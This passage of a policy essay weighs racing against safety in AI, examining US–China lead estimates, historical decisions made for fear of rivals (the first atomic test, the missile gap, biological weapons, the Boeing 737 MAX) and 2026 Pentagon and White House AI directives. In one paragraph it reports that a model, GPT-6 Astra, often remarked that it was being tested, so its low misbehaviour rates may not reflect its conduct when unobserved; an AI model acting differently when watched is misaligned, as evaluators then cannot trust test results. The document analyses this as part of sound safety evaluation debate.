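Nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead would be enough, and she thinks the reason is psychological. Although China has stayed months behind on general tests, people keep finding other reasons to think it is about to win, such as its engineers, its electricity and its data. Qian answers each one. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to use that power for computing. Developers in both countries train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. She warns that if each new worry raises the lead people demand, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

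The best reply is that no single number could be right, because some kinds of restraint use up more of the lead than others. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the size of the gap if the United States slowed down is what matters. This suggests a rule that the lead must exceed the amount the restraint would use up, plus a safety margin. Amodei's statement that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows is the same rule with a margin of zero.

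Aschenbrenner comes closest to saying how large a lead the United States would need. He says that a two-month lead would leave no room for safety, and he imagines a six-month delay at a critical moment. Together, these imply that he would want a lead of more than eight months before such a delay, which is within the range of current estimates of the US lead. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is attainable and would be "enormously advantageous", but doesn't say it is necessary.

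The rule works only if somebody states the margin in advance. With a lead of 6.5 months and a margin of three, the United States could accept a six-week halt, which would leave a lead of about five months. On the figures in the table, halving its developers' computing power would leave just enough of a lead, but a six-month halt would not. A more cautious official might choose a margin of six months and reject all three measures, and others could then argue about whether six is reasonable. A sensible margin also has to allow for the estimates of the lead, which vary by several months.

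The stricter export controls and better defences against distillation that the people Qian spoke to wanted are now in place, so they may soon have a chance to be specific. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to about nine months.

### Whether China is running the same race

Just Security quotes a 2025 conclusion by American intelligence agencies that China almost certainly aims to replace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". A country can pursue influence without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Alexander, drawing mostly on private conversations, describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind in models while putting AI to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) likewise argues that the word "race" obscures the differences between the two countries'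 strategies, and that Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to seek self-sufficiency in chips.

China's conduct fits that account. In January 2026, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect the domestic chip industry. If the government had thought the next few months would decide the balance of world power, it would probably have let them buy the chips.

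Some Chinese developers want to reach the frontier, though their government appears less ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate. Alexander names him as an exception to the general Chinese scepticism about superintelligence. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

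Chinese officials talk about AI safety too. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't comfortably accelerate without knowing that the brakes work. A speech to foreign business leaders is weak evidence of policy, however. Anthropic observes that Chinese researchers are increasingly concerned about safety, but that their laboratories' safety practices don't yet meet American standards.

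Even if China isn't racing to superintelligence, it could gain a military advantage by using slightly older models more widely. Anthropic accepts that faster adoption could outweigh having weaker models. But a country worried about this should focus on putting its own AI to use, and testing the most advanced models for a few more weeks would make little difference.

China's own caution may also depend on how far behind it feels. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing has tended to loosen controls on technology companies when it felt weak and tighten them when it felt strong. After ChatGPT appeared, it relaxed its rules to help Chinese companies catch up. Its confidence returned after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, though a weak economy now gives it a reason to keep controls loose. These controls are largely ideological and don't necessarily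 make AI safer. Still, if the pattern holds, American measures that push China further behind could make Beijing less willing to restrain its own developers.

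## Four earlier decisions made for fear of a rival

Nobody can yet check what China would have done if American developers had slowed down, but for older rivalries, archives and inquiries often show what the other side was doing. The four decisions below were hand-picked and are not a representative sample. Famous cases tend to have ended dramatically, and historians have little to write about when a company drops a safeguard without harm or keeps one without much disadvantage. The cases can therefore show how fear of a rival has misled people, but not how often it does.

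### The first atomic test

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, asked his colleagues whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might set off further fusion and spread the fire around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided they had to carry on, since German scientists were presumably working on a bomb too, but would try to measure the danger at the same time.

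Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck, in an interview she published in 1959, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He also reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues for judging such limits by the expected number of deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit of three in a million allowed for about 7,000 expected deaths. In peacetime, no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 7,000 bystanders. But the Second World War killed roughly 30,000 people a day on average, so a bomb that shortened it by a few hours would have saved as many lives, not counting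 future generations.

If Compton thought that giving up the bomb would make a Nazi victory 10 percentage points more likely, his limit and the break-even test together imply that he considered that victory about one 33,000th as bad as extinction.

Compton may never have set such a limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotes in her article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent finds it hard to see how any calculation could have produced the figure. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because he apparently never corrected an article that portrayed him as willing to risk everyone's lives. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday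 Hypothesis*, gives a different figure of one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

The physics is better established. When air gets hot enough for nitrogen to fuse, its electrons also radiate energy, most of which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if fusion produces heat faster than radiation removes it. Bethe soon concluded that this was incredibly unlikely. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out, in a comment that Horgan reproduces, that the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains at the worst temperature. No bomb that Teller and his colleagues were considering could have heated the air nearly that much. They conceded that some more complicated kind of burning remained a distant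 possibility.

The Livermore weapons laboratory checked again in 1975 by simulating an explosion about 15,000 times as powerful as the first test. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, by the laboratory's director (Batzel, 1975), called ignition of the air "completely impossible".

Popular versions of the story are wrong to suggest that the scientists knowingly gambled with the world. A few people could largely settle the frightening question on paper while everyone else kept working, and the safeguard took little or nothing from their lead. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating whether they will lose control of a system.

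The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, but it was mistaken. German scientists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money went to the V-2 rocket. In November 1944, Allied investigators captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month because his reason for joining no longer applied, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test of the bomb on 16 July.

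By then the United States had other reasons to hurry. It was still at war with Japan, and President Truman wanted to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. Those may have been good reasons, but a Soviet advantage at a conference was a much smaller loss than a Nazi victory, so it could justify much less risk.

The schedule mattered because the test also carried a real danger, radioactive fallout. To keep the bomb secret, the army did not warn people living nearby, and radioactive dust fell on their homes and ranches. In 2020 researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, though the figure is very uncertain. This harm was spread across many people and is far less widely known than the fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

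### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified history written for the CIA, reports that American officials then began to worry that Soviet missile development had overtaken their own. They feared that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

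Analysts had little evidence. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, describes the CIA's early estimates as shots in the dark and says the armed services' opinions often took precedence over the agency's. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, records what each part of the intelligence community had forecast the year before. The last row gives later American estimates.

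| | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimate | 10 to 25 launchers (September 1961) | 205 to 235 launchers (mid-1964, a year later) |

The "sharp downward revision" of September 1961 appears in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate since published by the State Department. Much of the new information came from Corona, a spy satellite that had returned its first photographs the year before. Even 10 to 25 launchers may have been too high an estimate, because a later one, also published by the State Department, concluded that the Soviet Union had stopped at four launchers for its first ICBM.

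The Air Force forecast the most Soviet missiles and would receive most of the money for American bombers and ICBMs. The Army and Navy competed with it for that money and made the lowest forecast, which was also the most accurate. An official who couldn't tell which service was right could at least have noticed that the forecasts for mid-1961 differed by a factor of four and that each service's forecast suited its budget. Estimates of China's position in AI vary less, and outsiders can test most of the models themselves.

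The analysts weren't simply alarmist, because the same new information strongly supported their estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe. Even a couple of dozen ICBMs could have destroyed some bomber bases, so the United States had good reason to take some precautions.

As one precaution, the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, where a surprise attack couldn't catch them. In January 1961 one broke up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board, killing three of its crew. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. The United States also placed medium-range missiles in Turkey, partly to make up for its supposed shortage of ICBMs. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them in the deal that ended the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

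The build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more. Historians disagree about how much the American missiles prompted the Soviet ones. But in 1961 Soviet leaders could see that the United States was ahead and still accelerating its build-up, so the mistaken American forecasts of a larger Soviet force may have helped to bring one about.

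The United States took nuclear risks to keep up with Soviet missiles, most of which didn't exist. It learned this from better intelligence within about a year of the first satellite photographs.

### Giving up biological weapons

A version of the competitive-disadvantage argument was available to President Nixon in 1969, and he rejected it. Tucker and Mahan (2009) write in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. In November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did, and keep only defensive research.

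His advisers doubted that the weapons would be reliable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American research could also show poorer countries how to kill on a large scale cheaply. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* calls it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" that would offset their nuclear arsenal. If so, the competitive argument favored giving up the weapons, because the leading country had the most to lose if they became common.

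Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its programme, setting up a network of nominally civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on plague and smallpox, which, unlike the agents in the American arsenal, spread from person to person. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that it existed in 1992.

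So the premise that rivals will go on regardless was true here. American restraint may even have encouraged the Soviet programme by offering a lead in a field the United States had left, though Soviet scientists probably didn't see it that way. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme before moving to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were carrying on in secret. Even a sincere promise gives a rival little reason to stop if nobody can check it.

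The United States did give up the option of retaliating in kind, according to a Department of the Army document on Nixon's ban. That loss would have mattered if the threat of American biological weapons had been the only thing preventing a Soviet attack, but the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax either. Vaccines, drugs and better intelligence would have helped more, and Nixon's decision allowed all three. The more serious harm may have been complacency, if trust in the treaty led the United States to spend less on defences than it would have with better information.

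The weapons program that gave the Soviet Union its advantage also endangered its own people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people living or working downwind. The United States avoided the risk of a similar accident by closing its own production lines.

The two countries never went to war, which makes American restraint look safer than it may have been, since the absence of a rare disaster is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the Soviet Union had used its plague or smallpox weapons in a war, historians might now cite 1969 as a warning against restraint, though it is hard to see how an American biological arsenal would have limited the damage.

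The case therefore shows that a side can hold back without losing much, even if its rival continues. That is most likely when the thing given up has a good substitute. Supporters of racing would reply that advanced AI has no good substitute, and if they are right about how powerful it will become, the case gives them little reason to change their minds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had the best evidence about its rival. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. By the middle of 2011, airlines had committed to buying more than 1,000. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In July American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing quickly offered a 737 with new engines too, and its board approved the 737 MAX in August.

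Airlines could save a good deal of money on the 737 MAX if pilots who already flew the older 737 could switch to it without flight simulator training. In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation, which found that Boeing had made avoiding this training a central aim. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training.

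The new engines made this harder. They were larger than the old ones, and the 737 sits low on the ground, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. When the nose was already high, they produced extra lift that tended to push it higher. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down. According to the committee, Boeing employees noted in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training, and proposed describing it as part of an existing system.

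MCAS originally acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and made it about four times as powerful. The new version relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator test and judged the result catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and to require only computer-based training. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the system, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

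On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a correction, about 15 more MAX aircraft might crash over the life of the fleet. Those crashes would be spread over decades, so the estimated risk was small for the few months Boeing expected the fix to take. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing another 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

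Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing's airliner deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. When the MAX returned, MCAS compared both sensors and had less power, and pilots had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had designed the aircraft to avoid.

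Boeing had good reason to fear Airbus, and it was probably sensible to answer the A320neo quickly. By early 2019 Boeing had about 5,000 orders for the MAX. Many airlines kept their orders after the crashes, partly because Airbus would have few aircraft to sell them for years. An AI company's customers can switch to a competitor far more easily than those airlines could.

Competition explains why Boeing wanted a re-engined 737, but it hardly explains why the company relied on one sensor when the aircraft had two. Giving every MAX customer the Southwest discount would have cost Boeing $5 billion on 5,000 aircraft, a little over a quarter of the $18 billion. A company that cared only about money might still have taken the risk if it thought skipping the training raised the chance of such a disaster by less than 25 percentage points. Ignoring the second sensor is harder to excuse, because using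 it would presumably have cost far less, so even a small reduction in the chance of a crash would have paid for it.

Anyone who skips a safeguard to protect a lead should therefore count the ways skipping it could lose the lead. If doing so makes a rival 5 percentage points less likely to overtake a developer, but adds a 3-point risk of an accident that would also lose it the lead, the developer's chance of staying ahead rises by only about 2 points. Boeing at least had investigators who could trace each crash to a cause within months and regulators who could ground every MAX. An AI developer whose product causes diffuse harm may have neither.

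## Differences between the two risks that the framing can hide

Officials and AI executives often pair the risk of moving too slowly with the risk of moving too fast, as if they differed only in size. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to avoid losing orders to Airbus, and its passengers bore most of the danger. The same two labels would have been accurate there, but they would have hidden the fact that Boeing could recover lost orders but not the lives of the 346 people who died. Seven questions help to show how else the two risks differ.

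| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Who bears each loss? | People accept more risk when it falls on others |
| Can anyone reverse it? | If so, it may be better to try first and correct mistakes later |
| Is the loss shared, or does it move an advantage from one party to another? | Hurrying can't improve everyone's position, but it can endanger everyone |
| What standard of proof must each risk meet? | A forecast may be enough for one while the other needs proven victims |
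| Does either have a number? | Without one, it is hard to say what evidence would change the answer |
| Will the choice come up once or repeatedly? | Small risks and short delays can both add up |
| Does the person weighing the risks gain from one answer? | That person may judge the evidence less strictly when it points that way |

Whether to test a system first or just try it often depends on reversibility. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound one is worth 10 if used today, and 8 if used after a month of testing that would catch any flaw. Testing first is therefore worth 4 on average. Using the system today is worth 5 on average, minus half the harm a flawed one would do. If users can switch off a flawed system after it has done harm worth 1, using it today is better, at 4.5. If the harm would be 30 and permanent, using it today is worth −10.

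A lead is relative, so if two countries both drop a month of testing, neither gains on the other, even though each government could truthfully have told its citizens that moving slowly was risky. Losing a lead can still do real harm, especially if the winner is a dictatorship.

### What the Pentagon ordered

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), compares the two risks in a 9 January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

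Hegseth backs this with orders. When officials buy AI models, a primary criterion must be whether the supplier can get its newest models into service within 30 days of public release. Seven showcase projects must each give a first demonstration within six months. One is to develop AI agents that help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks, and another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they are deploying. Within 180 days, officials must add a standard clause to AI contracts that permits "any lawful use".

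Hegseth's order that matters most for safety is about what he calls blockers, which include testing and certification as well as slow contracting and hiring. He tells staff to approach tradeoffs between risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, but it can't waive tests that Congress writes into law. According to the National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill required the department to develop rules for governing AI and to set up teams to oversee and assess its models.

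Hegseth never defines "alignment". AI researchers would take it to mean getting a model to act as intended, but he may have meant agreement among offices. The Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, shows that he used almost the same sentence in a speech a few days later, just after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". An order to stop waiting for every committee to agree is much easier to defend than an order to use models that may not act as intended. On either reading, his list of blockers still includes testing and certification.

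The public memo contains no evidence for the comparison. Hegseth doesn't name a rival or estimate how fast any rival is adopting AI, and he gives no example of the United States losing an advantage by testing something for too long. He says the United States is already ahead but, like the people Qian met in Washington, doesn't say how large a lead would be enough. A classified annex covers further projects and may contain some evidence.

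Hegseth also argued in the speech that the United States was running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". He complained of weapons that arrive years late and cost ten times what they should, and said that a department that never allows itself to fail never learns. In the Harvard student debate that the Belfer Center summarised, the team defending the administration's strategy argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk and being first is the best deterrent, so an imperfect strategy today would be better than a perfect one tomorrow. The opposing team replied that speed doesn't produce security by itself, and that AI's capabilities could outgrow the institutions meant to govern them.

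Late and overpriced weapons are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy things faster, but they are weak evidence about whether it can safely spend two more weeks testing an AI model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same standard should apply to an official's claim that waiting is the greater danger.

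### Putting the questions to the strategy

Even if Hegseth is right about which risk is larger, he is comparing their totals, whereas the break-even test compares how much a safeguard changes each one. Suppose the expected loss from moving too slowly is 100 and the expected loss from imperfect alignment is 40. A one-week safety test that adds 1 to the first and takes 20 off the second is well worth doing, but a one-year test that adds 50 to the first and takes 25 off the second isn't. Hegseth's claim applies equally to both safety tests, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

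Soldiers could suffer from either mistake, because they may face a better-equipped enemy or rely on a model that fails. Civilians near a target could too. The White House's fact sheet on a later directive, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), argues that AI can make military operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If that is true, delay could also lead to civilian deaths. But foreign civilians have no vote on how much testing American weapons get, and nobody can reverse a mistaken strike.

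A race in targeting can also leave everyone worse off. The military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text suggests that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. If each side removes that human because the other might, both lose a chance to catch mistakes without becoming faster than the other.

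The 30-day target also means the Pentagon faces this choice repeatedly. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. If each company releases three models a year, staff will face 24 such deadlines annually. If each hurried deployment carries an independent 0.5 percent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in a year is about 11 percent. If the Pentagon took 90 days instead of 30, it would always be 60 days further behind the newest public models. That lag wouldn't grow with each release, but the longer it lasts, the more likely a war is to begin while it matters.

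Some of the people involved have a financial interest in the outcome. Hegseth gave his speech at SpaceX's base in Texas, hosted by Elon Musk, and announced that the Pentagon would adopt Grok, the model made by Musk's xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) notes that he went ahead despite a global backlash against Grok for letting users create sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. In September he chose Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, to lead a study of future warfare with the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The study is meant to identify capabilities that the military lacks. Musk and Luckey may know a great deal about this, but their companies could profit if the study recommends buying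 more technology sooner.

Officials lower down have incentives too. Hegseth wants his staff to rank AI projects by speed and impact, which gives project leaders a reason to postpone tests. Under the old system, officials may have had the opposite incentive, because people are quicker to blame them for an accident than for late equipment. Hegseth had a point when he attacked the department's aversion to risk, but his remedy may replace a bias toward caution with a bias toward speed.

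Hegseth's critics sometimes overstate how far he went. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* claims that the department measures success by how quickly it adopts technology, "not by reliability or performance", but Hegseth also asked for measures of how much AI helps with missions. Some later rules are also careful. Since 8 September, Pentagon software teams have had to treat code written by AI as unverified and have a person approve any AI changes to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

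### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Trump tells them to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". But he also requires them to ensure that any AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to test it rigorously.

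He defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. AI researchers mean something close to this by alignment, so the president required something close to alignment five months after Hegseth, on one reading, had told his staff to accept imperfect alignment. The two positions are compatible, since no system is perfectly steerable, but they differ in emphasis.

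Trump also set deadlines for several pieces of work on testing and safety:

| Due in 2026 | What agencies must produce |
|---|---|
| 3 September | An updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | A policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements |
| 3 September | A plan for computing facilities that should include a range for testing AI, if money is available |
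| 3 October | A joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, submitted to the White House for review |

Agencies must also give priority to research on making AI more reliable and controllable. However, Trump doesn't say how long the tests should take, what result a model must achieve or who can stop a deployment if it fails. Nor does he say whether agencies should cut testing short or exceed Hegseth's 30 days if proper testing takes longer. Outsiders may never see some of the test methods, because agencies can classify them.

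The directive on autonomous weapons has attracted the most attention. The existing version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes guidelines meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes it as the policy that governs how the Pentagon tests and deploys such weapons. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the update due in September. Even the directive's scope may be hard to settle because, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

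Trump requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's approval, which affects how easily anyone could reverse a mistake. This follows a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government has good reason not to let a supplier switch off a system during a war. But OpenAI began to undo its faulty ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, and a supplier that found a similar fault in a military model would need permission first. Fixing the fault needn't take long if agencies monitor their systems and can correct them themselves, which is how Trump defines controllability.

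Observers disagree about the memorandum as a whole. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Nguyen and Horowitz, both former national security officials, give separate assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen thinks the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, but warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Horowitz finds more continuity than change from President Biden's policy, and doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

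The text supports Klare on testing, since Trump orders agencies to build up testing, which Hegseth had listed as a blocker. It doesn't specify how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, so officials still have to weigh the two case by case.

### The same questions for arguments for caution

People who argue for caution can hide differences too. They often describe the harm a delay might prevent and overlook the people it can hurt, such as soldiers who needed a better defence. Short delays can also add up. A developer that puts off training by six weeks for each of six successive models loses 36 weeks, or just over eight months. That is more than Epoch's seven-month estimate of the average American lead, although rivals who learn from the developer's models would also slow down somewhat.

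Advocates of caution may also demand proof that no test can provide. Apollo had good reason not to draw strong conclusions from GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, since the model often mentioned that it was being tested. But if advocates treat bad results as proof of danger and dismiss good ones because the model might have recognised the test, no result could justify a release. They should say before testing begins what evidence would satisfy them.

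Some advocates of restraint assume that rivals will reciprocate. Companies have copied one another's safety procedures, but the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own. If an advocate would recommend restraint even if the rival carried on at full speed, perhaps because most of the danger comes from the developer's own system, the case doesn't depend on reciprocity. If the advocate would then recommend racing again, they have to explain how anyone would discover the rival's cheating and how much of the lead would be left by that point.

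A dictatorship, like extinction, might be permanent. The Soviet Union collapsed, but its rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and Aschenbrenner fears that robot police never would. Nobody knows whether he is right, but even a small chance that he is makes a large difference to the expected loss. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100, permanent domination by a dictatorship as 50, and domination that eventually ends as 1. If every dictatorship ends, the expected loss from one is 1. With a 10 percent chance that it would be permanent, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9, nearly six times as much.

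A delay can still be worthwhile. A safeguard that makes domination 1 percentage point more likely is worth keeping if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.06 points. If every dictatorship eventually ended, 0.01 points would be enough. Advocates of racing can make the opposite error by treating every lost month as a step towards permanent domination, even though most of the rivals that American developers worry about are other American companies.

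People who argue for caution can also have interests at stake. Outside evaluators may gain work and influence from longer testing, and a large developer may welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford. Officials who fear blame may prefer a delay because nobody will trace its victims to them. These interests don't show that their arguments are wrong, just as Musk's contracts don't show that the Pentagon should move slowly. But they are a reason to have someone else check the estimates.

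### When the comparison is fair

Comparing the two risks is fair when the comparison is about a specific safeguard and what that safeguard would change, includes everyone who might be hurt, and applies the same standard of evidence to both risks. It should also cover the same period and the same number of decisions on each side. The comparison can still be fair if one loss is permanent and the other temporary, as long as it includes that difference.

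Hegseth came much closer to this in September 2026, when he ordered faster approval of equipment that defends against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Both risks are concrete and can be measured in lives over the next few months, and commanders have test results for the system. They can get temporary approval if testing suggests the risk is low or manageable. The military services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, so the order mainly removes checks that would add little.

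Suppose a base faces a 10 percent chance each month of a drone attack that would kill five soldiers, and a new defence system would stop half of such attacks. Delaying the system six months for a safety review would then lead to 6 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.5 more deaths on average. If the worst possible failure is that the system shoots down an airliner with 150 people on board, the review has to lower the chance of that by more than 1 percentage point to be worth the delay. The soldiers and the passengers are different people, but the calculation gives their lives equal weight. A commander who doubts the 10 percent figure can look up how often drones have attacked.

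The drone rules still favour approval. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates the safety reviews, but an official who approves one apparently does not. If officials had to sign an explanation for either decision, they would be equally answerable for a soldier who died waiting for the equipment and a bystander it killed because they approved it too soon.

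## Rules that bind every competitor

A company that says it would keep a safeguard if its rivals did is giving a reason to require all of them to keep it. In the break-even test, skipping a safeguard is worthwhile only because it lowers the probability of losing the lead. If every relevant rival has to keep the same safeguard, no company falls behind by keeping it, and competition no longer justifies even a small added risk. The company may still object that safeguards delay useful products, but that is the kind of tradeoff Jones and Bostrom weighed, and it would exist even without rivals.

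The competitive-disadvantage argument supports either accepting the risk or binding rivals to the same safety rule. So anyone who recommends accepting the risk has to explain why a common rule is unavailable or would come too late.

### What a common rule has to do

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two firms could expect 50 each if both kept a safeguard and 25 each if both dropped it. If only one dropped it, that firm could expect 60 and the other nothing. Suppose a government fines any firm that drops the safeguard. If the fine is more than 10, each firm does better to keep the safeguard as long as it expects the other to keep it. If the fine is more than 25, each does better to keep it whatever the other does. Both firms then keep it, pay no fine and can expect 50 each instead of 25, so both should want the fine.

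The rule works only if the government can catch violations. If inspectors would find only one in five, the fine has to be more than 125, which may be more than a firm can pay. The rule also has to cover every rival that matters. If a third firm can drop the safeguard and take the prize, the other two face the same competitive pressure as before.

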